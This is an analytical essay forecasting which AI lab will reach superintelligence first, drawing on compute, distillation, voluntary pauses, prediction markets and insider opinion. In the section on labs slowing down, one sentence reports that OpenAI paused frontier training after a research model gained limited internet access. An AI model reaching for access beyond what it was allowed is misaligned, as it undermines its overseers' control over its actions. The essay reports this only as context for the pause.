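Followers can save money on failed experiments by waiting to see what works for the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind and needs much less effort to keep the same speed. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. They also reuse proven ways of saving computing power, buy similar training data more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts and pick up ideas that leak at parties in San Francisco. Spying may help them too. ChinaTalk estimates that together these advantages roughly halve the Chinese labs' lag, to six or seven months.

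American rivals can do most of the same things, and they can also hire the leader's staff. Amodei led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic in 2021. If Newman is right, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by early 2026. This is the best example of know-how moving between labs and changing who leads, and it took about five years. A new hire may bring a useful trick within weeks, but building a new leading lab around such people has so far been slow.

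Copying helps a trailing lab catch up more than it helps it get ahead, because once the lab draws level it has nothing left to copy. To be first, it needs an advantage of its own, such as more chips or a better idea. Copying makes that advantage more useful, because the lab doesn't need it to close the whole gap.

The leader can also stop followers from distilling its best model by keeping it for its own research, since distillation needs access to a model's answers. Newman pointed out that in the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted in August that Epoch AI's index put the Chinese labs only about four months behind. On that measure, a Chinese lab should by then have had a model as good as the Mythos preview, but the update expressed doubt that any did. If the labs increasingly keep their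 best models private, the gap between their best models may be growing while the gap between their public models shrinks.

Chips are harder for one lab to monopolise. AMD sells to any lab that can pay, so the design work that OpenAI's models sped up may also help Anthropic. Google lets Anthropic use its chips. New contracts can also change the labs' ranking quickly. In May, by one estimate, OpenAI had twice as much future data-centre capacity under contract as Anthropic, but by late November Anthropic had committed more money to computing than OpenAI had. Dollars and capacity are different measures, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks.

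The last reply is that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year. Speeding up research a hundredfold would make the cost halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. If research at the ordinary pace would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the accelerated research would hit them in about 18 to 37 days. The leader would then slow down, and a rival three months behind could close much of the gap.

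If the leader runs out of easy discoveries before it reaches superintelligence, it has to wait for new chips or a new idea, which gives rivals time to catch up. If it reaches superintelligence before those discoveries run out, it does so within weeks, while a rival three months behind is still close to where it started. Diminishing returns would then reduce the leader's advantage afterwards without changing who was first.

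### How the arrival date changes the pick

If the gap changes only by random drift, the leader is always the favourite. A rival can become the favourite only if it has a lasting advantage that lets it gain ground every year. If the rival gains d months a year on average, the leader's chance of being ahead after t years is Φ((L − dt) / (s√t)), so the rival becomes the favourite after L/d years. For a three-month lead and a rival that gains one month a year, that happens after three years. The leader's chance of being ahead is 69% after one year, 45% after four and 29% after ten.

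Google is the obvious candidate for such a rival. Newman credited it with almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and with large profits that do not depend on AI. A forecaster who thinks those resources will eventually put Google ahead should pick Anthropic or OpenAI if superintelligence is a year away and Google if it is ten years away. In this example, someone who thinks only those two dates are possible should switch to Google once the chance of the one-year date falls below about 52%.

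A longer wait leaves room for surprises as well as steady gains. Newman suggests that robots might become more important than software agents, which would help China because it leads in making motors, batteries and other parts. A startup might also find a better approach and overtake everyone. Newman thinks the two current leaders are at least as likely to adopt the idea themselves, and expects one of them to stay ahead for at least the next few years. But they would have to learn of the idea in time, and a startup with a powerful enough idea might not publish it.

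Recent forecasts favour today's leaders because they predict an early date. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, its forecasters, including Lifland, all expected that 2027 would bring an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to Basu, Christiano gave one-in-three odds of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the labs that an early date would favour.

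The dates moved a long way in three months, mainly because of METR's report on a single company. A forecaster who shortened their timeline because of that report should also raise the leaders' chances of being first. Anthropic should not get all of that increase, because a short timeline helps any lab near the front, and OpenAI is about level with Anthropic.

### Labs that slow down on purpose

Leaders can also give up time voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had already paused GPT-6 Astra's training for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run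 was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed starting to pretrain its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American labs are so close together, and said it would last longer if the safety work was not ready. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would make every frontier lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

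Anthropic may lose much less than six weeks, which would be almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because research continues while the run is postponed, so a January run can presumably use better methods than a November one. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over its research, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

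These estimates are of arrival dates, not of which lab will be first. But if only the leading lab slows down, its lead shrinks by the amount of time it loses. The table applies this to the first model above, with a leader three months ahead of one rival. For the waiting periods, it uses the estimated delay to the automation of white-collar work, the closest of these milestones to superintelligence.

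| What the leader does alone | Time lost | Chance of being ahead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 77% |
| Postpones a run by six weeks, by Lifland's estimate | 2–3 days | 77% |
| Postpones a run by six weeks and loses all of it | 6 weeks | 66% |
| Waits 14 days with every new model | About 4 weeks | 70% |
| Waits 60–90 days with every new model | 3.5–5 months | 31–45% |

The last row shows why a lab would want a law instead of a promise. A company that waited 60 to 90 days alone would probably lose its lead, but a rule for every American lab would delay them all by a similar amount and leave their order much the same.

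If American labs were delayed, they would lose some of their lead over Chinese labs, though probably less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk argues that followers slow down when the leader does, because they have less to copy. If American labs kept each model private for another six months, Chinese labs would have to work from models six months older, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. American labs would lose more of their lead if their computing power or use of automated research were limited, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to lose all of it.

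Outsiders cannot check how much time Anthropic gave up because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Investors were not worried, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

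A forecaster should therefore give Anthropic's postponed run little weight for now, and more if January passes without training starting. The delay could even help the company stay ahead. According to the prospectus, one purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, of a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future. If a theft would erase a lead of six and a half months over the Chinese labs, a delay that sets Anthropic back two or three days has to cut the chance of theft by between one and two percentage points to be worthwhile. If it sets the company back the full six weeks, it has to cut that chance by about 21 percentage points.

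## Finding and reading the consensus

A forecaster who has chosen a lab can compare that choice with the consensus pick, which is the lab that a stated group of informed observers most often favours at a stated date. The pick can vary with both the group and the date. In November 2025, forecasters on one site favoured Google while traders on another favoured OpenAI, and within weeks many industry insiders were saying that Anthropic had pulled ahead of both.

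### What each group has believed

Metaculus and Manifold have the longest records on who will reach AGI first. Other groups have answered narrower questions. In November 2025, more than 300 people answered an anonymous survey at Cerebral Valley, an AI conference in San Francisco run by the journalist Eric Newcomer. *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reported that founders of AI companies were the largest group of respondents, followed by investors. One question was whose model would top a web-development leaderboard at the end of 2026.

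Around the turn of 2026, Newman reported a "near-consensus among insiders" for Anthropic but did not say who the insiders were or how many had shared their views. A year after the survey, Newcomer and the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners ranked the most promising private AI companies in *The AI 100*.

| Date | Group | Question | Favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold, 51 traders | First to reveal AGI | OpenAI 31%, Google 20%, Anthropic 16% |
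| April 2025 | Manifold, 43 traders | Leader at the end of 2025 | OpenAI 32%, Google 17%, Anthropic 14% |
| By early November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 forecasters | First to develop AGI | Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% |
| November 2025 | Manifold, 60 traders | First to reveal AGI | OpenAI 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12% |
| November 2025 | Cerebral Valley, over 300 people | Top of a web-development leaderboard at the end of 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, then Google |
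| About November 20, 2025 | Metaculus, 61 forecasters | First to develop AGI | Alphabet 35.2%, OpenAI 21.5%, Anthropic 17.7% |
| Late 2025 | Two other Manifold markets, according to The Information | First to develop AGI | Google DeepMind |
| Turn of 2026 | Insiders, according to Second Thoughts | Ahead in the areas that mattered | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, 78 forecasters | First to develop AGI | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% |
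| November 2026 | Newcomer and Bessemer | Most promising private AI company | Anthropic, then OpenAI |

The Metaculus figures changed slowly. Between late November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic rose 8.7 percentage points and overtook OpenAI, which rose 0.1. Most of Anthropic's gain came from the less likely answers, whose combined share fell from 25.6% to 18.9%, while Alphabet lost only 2.1 points.

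Seventeen people joined the question in those seven months. If Metaculus took a plain average and nobody else had changed their forecast, the newcomers would have had to give Anthropic 58% on average. That seems too high, so some of the earlier forecasters probably raised their figures too. (Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newcomers could have produced the same change with a somewhat lower figure.)

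The June figures predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and METR's report on Anthropic, and the percentages have probably changed since. According to Metaculus, 98 people had made a forecast by the autumn.

The crowds agree much more about what kind of organisation will build AGI. In October 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 89% chance that it would come from a group within a for-profit corporation and a 10% chance that it would come from a government project. Two years later the figures were 87% and 11%. Manifold's traders gave governments a 9% chance in both April and November 2025. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* gave a 67% chance to a company that mainly sells access to its models. The other 33% includes governments and labs such as Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't sell a product.

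### Why the groups disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The people at Cerebral Valley expected OpenAI to top the leaderboard, but the private company they most wanted to invest in was Anthropic, and OpenAI came second when they were asked to name a startup to bet against. Someone could hold all three views if they thought OpenAI had excellent models but was overvalued. Google's parent company is publicly traded, so Google could not win the investment question and is left out of Newcomer's AI 100. Neither result is evidence that insiders prefer Anthropic to Google.

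The questions also cover different periods. Metaculus's runs until 2075, while Manifold's question on the first reveal closes at the end of 2029. A longer period gives a company with large, lasting resources more time to use them, so it makes sense that Google's odds are higher on Metaculus.

The period cannot explain everything, though. In April 2025, Manifold's traders gave each lab almost the same chance of leading at the end of that year as of being first to reveal AGI by 2029. They may have expected the order to last for four years, or they may have based both answers on who was ahead that spring.

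Forecasters can learn little about which lab will be first from prediction markets on AGI announcements. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI a 14% chance each of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. These odds barely differ, and only 11 people had traded. In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%, according to The Information.

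Informed people can disagree even about the same event on the same day. In August 2026, Kalshi had a market on which company would lead LiveBench's Coding Average, a coding test, on December 31. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, compared the market with a panel of eight experts. Traders were paying nearly 60 cents for a contract that would return a dollar if Anthropic won, while the panel's median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

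Anthropic led the test at the time, 85.99 to 83.94. The traders seem to have put more weight on that lead, while seven of the eight experts pointed out that OpenAI had not yet released a specialised coding version of its latest model. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. If one of those won, all nine Kalshi contracts would be worth nothing.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open had already missed a similar outcome in the question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, about a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles. Their final forecast was 29% for OpenAI and 28% for "another organization", which was the correct answer. Only 23 people took part, compared with an average of 136 for the site's questions in their first six months.

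In autumn 2026, only 98 people had forecast who will be first to AGI on Metaculus, compared with about 1,900 on its question about when general AI will arrive. In such a small group, a few enthusiasts can move the result. People also forget about their forecasts. A prediction on a 50-year question can still count months or years after the forecaster last thought about it, so a figure dated June 2026 may partly reflect opinions from August 2025.

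Manifold's traders mostly bet play money, so they lose little by betting carelessly. One complained that people were bullish on OpenAI "for no reason at all" while Anthropic was hiring away its staff. The site offers new users 1,000 units of play money for free, and this trader bet 50 against OpenAI.

### What happens when money is tied up for decades

Real money attracts more traders, but mostly to questions that will be settled soon. In October 2026, a Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock-market listing drew $6 million in trades, and another on its closing valuation drew about $3 million, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. By contrast, a Manifold market on when the first general AI will arrive, which closes in 2100, had 23 traders.

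Prices of long-dated contracts are also less accurate because traders could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in T years if Lab A is first, and a trader thinks the probability is p. If safe investments earn r a year, the contract is worth p/(1 + r)^T to the trader today. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if Lab A is not first, is worth (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T. The two together cost $1, so the trader has a reason to buy the first contract only if its price is below p/(1 + r)^T, and the second only if the price of the first is above 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T. Between those prices, the trader expects to earn more from a safe investment than from either contract.

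The table shows that range for a trader who is certain the right probability is 35%, could earn 5% a year in interest elsewhere, and earns no interest from the exchange.

| Time until the contract pays | Prices the trader would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 34.9 to 35.3 cents |
| 1 year | 33 to 38 cents |
| 10 years | 21 to 60 cents |
| 50 years | 3 to 94 cents |

Over ten years, the price could therefore stay as low as 25 cents or as high as 55 cents even if every trader believes the probability is 35%. The range is narrower on an exchange that pays interest on stakes. A market on superintelligence has the further problem that nobody knows what a dollar will be worth to its owner after superintelligence arrives.

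Metaculus avoids the problem of forgone interest because its forecasters don't stake money. But they may have to wait until 2076 for their score, which gives them little reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

### Hinton's guess

In early December 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, guessed that Google would win the AI race. He told Business Insider that he was surprised by how long Google had taken to overtake OpenAI, and that "they're beginning to overtake it", as quoted in Business Today's *Geoffrey Hinton praises Google’s AI efforts, saying 'Google to overtake OpenAI'* (2025).

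One of his reasons was that Google had just launched Gemini 3 and an image generator, Nano Banana Pro. According to The Daily Star's *Google will surpass OpenAI in AI race*, he also mentioned Google's many researchers, its vast data and its custom chips, which he called a "big advantage". He said Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had built large chatbots before anyone else but held them back.

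Google had most of those advantages throughout the three years when OpenAI led, so they can't explain why it began to overtake OpenAI in late 2025, when the new evidence was Gemini 3. Lasting resources are a better reason to expect Google to win a long race, though FutureSearch did not find them persuasive a month later.

Hinton has close ties to Google. In 2012 he and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, built a neural network that could recognise objects in pictures, and Google later paid $44 million for the company he founded on that technology, according to Fortune (2024). He then worked at Google for ten years. Deschamps (2025) reported that he left in May 2023 because he wanted to warn about AI freely, without worrying about the consequences for Google.

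Hinton's guess may be biased because he knows Google's strengths from the inside and has never worked at its rivals. A less likely source of bias is a gift of 10 million Canadian dollars to create a professorship in his name, which Google announced in the same week as his guess in *We're celebrating Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto*. The university promised to match the gift. The money pays for recruiting another researcher and does not go to Hinton, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton is also unlikely to be repaying a favour, because he gave up his job at Google to criticise the company freely.

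His guess added little to what forecasters already believed. Metaculus's crowd had Alphabet well ahead of OpenAI before Gemini 3 came out, and within a few days of the launch its estimate for Alphabet had risen only from 34.6% to 35.2%. The number of forecasters stayed at 61. By June 2026 the estimate had fallen to 33.1%. If one of those two companies were certain to be first, the crowd's figures would imply a chance of about 62% for Alphabet in November and 61% in June.

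One successful model should not change a 50-year forecast much, so the small movement may reflect good judgment. It may also mean that few of the 61 forecasters looked at the question that week. Hinton gave no probability or date, so we can't tell whether he was more confident than the crowd. We also don't know what he thought of Anthropic, because the two reports compare Google only with OpenAI.

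### How insiders come to agree

People who follow AI closely look at the same few rankings. PYMNTS describes the Artificial Analysis index as the independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Polymarket and Kalshi have both used the votes on Arena to settle their "best model" markets, and the organisers of Cerebral Valley took their question from Arena too. If a ranking overrates a lab, investors, journalists and traders will tend to overrate it as well.

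Insiders also write software with the same tools. Newman reports that when insiders agreed on Anthropic, Claude Code was the almost undisputed leader among coding agents. By May 2026, after OpenAI had improved its rival tool Codex, many insiders were moving back to OpenAI for coding and research, and the agreement on Anthropic weakened. Using a model daily provides good evidence about that model, but none about Google's chip supply or OpenAI's unreleased models.

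People who follow the AI race also talk to each other, so their opinions may share a source. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's new models, was potentially really good because feedback on it had been remarkably positive. Mowshowitz had not yet reviewed the model at length. Readers who repeat that opinion may seem to confirm it, even though they got it from the same early users. At that year's Cerebral Valley conference, Qasar Younis, who runs the software company Applied Intuition, urged people to get out of the San Francisco echo chamber. Newcomer quoted him comparing local investors to the synthetic data that labs use to train models: "they help, but they can also get, like, really weird outcomes".

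A large group is less useful when its members rely on the same sources. If any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of N forecasts is as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 people at Cerebral Valley are equivalent to about 10 independent forecasters, and the 78 on Metaculus to about 9. With a correlation of 0.3, both groups are equivalent to about 3. Nobody has measured the correlation in either group, but it is probably higher among founders and investors who live in one city than among strangers on a website.

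Many insiders also own stakes in the labs they are judging. An investor in Anthropic gains if others come to think it will win. In the November 2026 poll at Cerebral Valley, 80% of respondents thought the AI industry was in a bubble, yet they were almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale. Respondents could consistently hold both views because a share can rise for months before a bubble bursts, but their optimism was about the share price, not about who will build superintelligence.

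New releases can change opinion within weeks. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that in December 2025, after the release of Gemini 3, bettors favoured Google for the following year. By March 2026 they favoured Anthropic for both that month and the end of the year. In October, Google was the favourite again. Over roughly the same period, Alphabet's figure on Metaculus moved by no more than about two points between readings.

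### What a 97% price measures

On March 24, 2026, traders on both Polymarket and Kalshi gave Anthropic about a 97% chance of having the best AI model that month, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). The winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on Arena on March 31. Claude models already held the top two places, so Anthropic could lose only if a rival released a better model and it won enough votes within a week.

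The same traders were much less sure about later dates. The October prices come from 商傳媒.

| Best model at the end of | Date of the price | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | March 24 | 97% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| June 2026 | March 24 | 57% | 27% | 28% |
| December 2026 | March 24 | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| October 2026 | About October 13 | 23% | 70% | Under 1% |

The June prices, including 5% for xAI, add up to 116%, so they can't all be probabilities. Dividing each by the total lowers Anthropic's chance to 49%. The December prices for all the listed labs add up to 103%, and the same correction gives Anthropic 47%. Anthropic's corrected chance falls from 97% to 49% in the first three months and hardly changes in the next six. Traders apparently expected the current ranking to lose most of its predictive value by the summer. This comparison is rough because the June prices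 are from Polymarket and the December prices are from Kalshi.

Superintelligence may be years away, so traders' confidence about Arena rankings in a given week is of little use in forecasting who will reach it first. The price also covers only released models and depends on which answers ordinary users prefer. In October 2026, traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having the best model. The same month, OpenAI published solutions to open mathematics problems from a model it had not released. These facts are compatible because the market was not about OpenAI's strongest model. The payout also doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so traders who back the winner earn the same whether it wins by one point or a hundred.

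The price stays 3 points short of 100% partly because traders have little to gain by closing the gap. PredictMarketCap points out that a trader who pushed the price close to 100% would risk $99.90 to win 10 cents, with the money tied up for days.

The price is still slight evidence about superintelligence, because the eventual winner probably spends more months on top of Arena than its rivals do. Suppose a forecaster gives Anthropic a 25% chance of being first, and thinks it would top Arena in 45% of months if it is going to be first and in 30% if it is not. Seeing Anthropic on top in one month multiplies the odds by 45/30, or 1.5, which raises the chance to 33%. Each further month on top raises it less, because the same model often stays there, and when Google takes over, the forecaster has to reverse much of the increase.

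### The consensus in December 2026

No single lab was the consensus pick at the end of 2026. The latest crowd probabilities for who will reach AGI first, from Metaculus in June, favour Alphabet. Newman's insiders would probably name Anthropic or OpenAI, but they were mostly judging coding tools and current models. A claim to be betting against the consensus is therefore unclear unless it names the group. Picking Alphabet, for example, goes against the insiders but agrees with Metaculus.

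A forecaster can also combine the crowd's figures with their own. The illustrative forecast built from Newman's elimination and FutureSearch's ranks gave Anthropic 33%, OpenAI 29% and Google 15%. Averaging it equally with Metaculus's June figures gives Anthropic 30%, OpenAI 25% and Google 24%, so Anthropic still leads. Google comes first only if the crowd gets more than about 73% of the weight, which would be hard to justify because its figures are six months old and concern AGI instead of superintelligence. Still, a forecaster who gives Google only 15% should be able to explain why they disagree with the 78 people whose combined forecast gave it twice as much.

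## Testing a pick that goes against the consensus

Anyone who picks a candidate other than Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI disagrees with both Metaculus's forecasters and Newman's insiders. That person may know something the others don't, or may only give more weight to a fact everyone knows. It helps to ask how the forecasters and insiders would reply, what could show the pick to be wrong within a year, and what the person making it gains if people believe it.

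### Underrated or most likely

Suppose a market prices Lab D at 3%, so that a contract paying $1 if Lab D is first costs 3 cents. A forecaster who has studied the lab thinks 6% is right. If so, the market underrates Lab D and the contract is a good bet, because it is worth twice its price. But Lab D is still far from the most likely winner, and the buyer will lose 94 times in 100. The buyer also forgoes interest while waiting. At 5% a year, the contract is worth less than 3 cents today if the payout is more than about 14 years away.

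The buyer would learn almost nothing from losing the bet. The market price implied a 97% chance that Lab D would lose, and the buyer's estimate was 94%, so a loss shifts the odds between their views by only about 3%. People who back long shots can be wrong for years without finding out, which is why their arguments need testing before the result is known.

Picking a long shot requires much stronger evidence than showing that it is underrated. In the illustrative forecast based on Newman's elimination, Anthropic had 33% and Meta 4%. Raising Meta to 8% requires evidence that is about twice as likely to appear if Meta will be first as if another lab will. For Meta to overtake Anthropic, the evidence would have to be more than eight times as likely.

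### Political favour and xAI

In early 2025, a writer on LessWrong ranked the organisations that might build superintelligence first and put xAI at the top because of Musk's position in the new Trump administration. The writer saw a serious possibility that a superintelligence built at xAI would start out with access to a social network, rockets, robots, brain implants and government information systems. The writer did not think xAI had the best technology and named OpenAI as the possible technical leader.

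Most of that argument concerns how powerful the system would be once it existed. Rockets do not help a lab finish first, but political favour could, because a friendly government can speed up permits for power plants, steer contracts to the lab or obstruct its rivals. Political favour would matter most if officials ever decided who may train the largest models, since their decision could count for more than the quality of a lab's research team.

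The advantage proved unreliable. In June 2025, Trump said Musk had "lost his mind" and threatened to cut off federal contracts to Musk's companies, according to *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026), a newsletter article written with help from Claude. In July, the Pentagon chose xAI to help it use AI for national security, but it also chose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

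xAI's political position looked strongest in February 2026. Until then, Claude had been the only model available in the classified systems that the military uses for intelligence, weapons development and planning operations. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" and signed an agreement for Grok, according to RTVI's *Нейросеть Илона Маска Grok допустили к секретным военным системам США*. Google and OpenAI were already negotiating similar deals. In August, the Pentagon added Grok to its general AI portal and added ChatGPT at the same time, while Gemini was already there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

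By October, Musk was back in Trump's favour. Trump gave him a National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure", after Musk reportedly put about $366 million into the midterm elections.

None of this has made Grok the best model. In July 2026, Musk named Anthropic as the front-runner and admitted, "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reports that in August he renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and that in November the president of SpaceX's AI division told employees they were falling behind Anthropic. Musk has an incentive to promote Grok, so these admissions are better evidence than a rival's criticism would be. The LessWrong writer worked for none of the labs and had no obvious stake in the ranking.

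*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to the two companies. Once SpaceX delivers everything in the contracts, they will pay it about $4 billion a month. That money could fund a later attempt to catch up, but in the meantime the computers help SpaceX's competitors. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) believe SpaceX has kept the option to reclaim them, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a report from the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis.

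The deadline for Musk's prediction that Grok 5 should exceed Claude Opus 5.5 is February 10, 2027. If Grok 5 misses it, the technical case for SpaceX is weaker. A separate test of the political case is whether the government gives SpaceX something by the end of 2027 that its rivals cannot get, such as exclusive data or priority for electricity. If that doesn't happen while Musk is on such good terms with Trump, political favour deserves very little weight.

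### Meta's rate of improvement

In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (July 9, 2026), Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues called it "very possible" that Meta's AI would be better than Google's within six months. They also gave Meta the best chance of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's models were still mediocre, but they argued for judging Meta by how fast it was improving, not by where it stood.

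Meta's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose steeply, from 18 for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 52 for Muse Spark a year later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But two scores are too few to establish a trend, especially when the first is from an unusually bad model. A lab that starts far behind can also improve by copying other labs, which gets harder as it catches up.

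Kan and colleagues therefore needed reasons to expect the improvement to continue, and they offered three.

Meta was building five data-centre campuses of more than a gigawatt each, and *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reported that it had contracted for over 5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. The paper projected that Meta would have more AI computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. Meta uses much of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted only the sites they could assign to its AI lab and still found the lab's training capacity comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

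They thought Meta's data was its most underappreciated advantage. Labs improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises whole tasks and a checker rewards good results. Realistic tasks are scarce, and labs pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. Meta had begun recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, which show how people do office work. An AI can use thousands of recordings of similar jobs to draft the rules for marking the results. In May, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to build tasks full time. For comparison, experts working through Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such data, logged hours equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers in the second quarter.

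The third reason was Meta's hiring. It had recruited at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, mostly from OpenAI, and later added several members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team. In April 2026 it hired three members of OpenAI's computing team, though one had left by July over problems with Meta's culture.

Most observers knew about Meta's data centres and pay packages, so the disagreement was largely about how much these mattered. Newman knew about Meta's resources too but expected Meta to waste them through dysfunction. Some of SemiAnalysis's own reporting supports Newman. Employees in Meta's chip division told SemiAnalysis that plans changed constantly and that there was no clear decision-making. SemiAnalysis had also seen a lab with a lot of computing power fail to take the lead before. In 2025 it estimated that Colossus 2 would give xAI more computing power than Meta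 or Anthropic by the third quarter, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI's original Colossus data centre ran at less than half its capacity that year.

Meta and Google then kept overtaking each other. The table uses the Artificial Analysis index, which changed in late October.

| Date in 2026 | Meta | Google | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 4 | Third among labs | Seventh among labs | Meta |
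| September 30 | Outside the top three labs | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 points | Google |
| October 13 | Muse Wonder Full, 56 points | Gemini 4 Argon, 53 points | Meta |
| Late October, revised index | Muse Wonder Full, 50 points | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 points | Google |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first ranking and announced Google's return to the top three in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The October scores come from Hindustan Times and Tom's Hardware. Muse Wonder Full's score fell from 56 to 50 because the revised tests were harder.

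Google was still ahead in the second half of November. Its cheaper Gemini 4 Neon ranked third on the index (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Meta's newest release was Muse Ember, a small model that scored 36 and appealed mainly because of its price (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

If the forecast only required Meta to pass Google at some point, it came true in less than two months. If it was about who would be ahead six months later, it can't be settled until January 9, 2027, and Meta probably needs a new model before then. The original wording, "better than Google by then", is closer to the second reading. The index is also an imperfect measure. Gemini 4 Carbon trailed Muse Wonder on knowledge work, and *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) described complaints that Gemini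 4 did worse in real use than its scores implied.

SemiAnalysis did much worse with a bolder forecast. On August 7, after Google replaced the leadership of DeepMind and several famous researchers left, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of having a state-of-the-art model again had "dropped to zero". Less than 12 weeks later, Google topped the index. Kan and colleagues had considered whether new leaders would do better, but dismissed the possibility because they blamed Google's problems on its slow and timid culture. Google was also selling more than 20% of its upcoming AI chips directly to Anthropic. That was good evidence of weak commitment and a reason to lower Google's odds, but it didn't justify putting them at zero.

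SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, so it gains when a striking forecast proves right and may lose little when one proves wrong. Others can also overstate its forecasts when repeating them. The headline of 卜's article, *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*, turned "very possible" into an expectation. The article reports that Meta's shares rose about 4% on the day of the July report. Kan quoted a prominent Anthropic researcher on the value of training data and disclosed that the researcher is his roommate.

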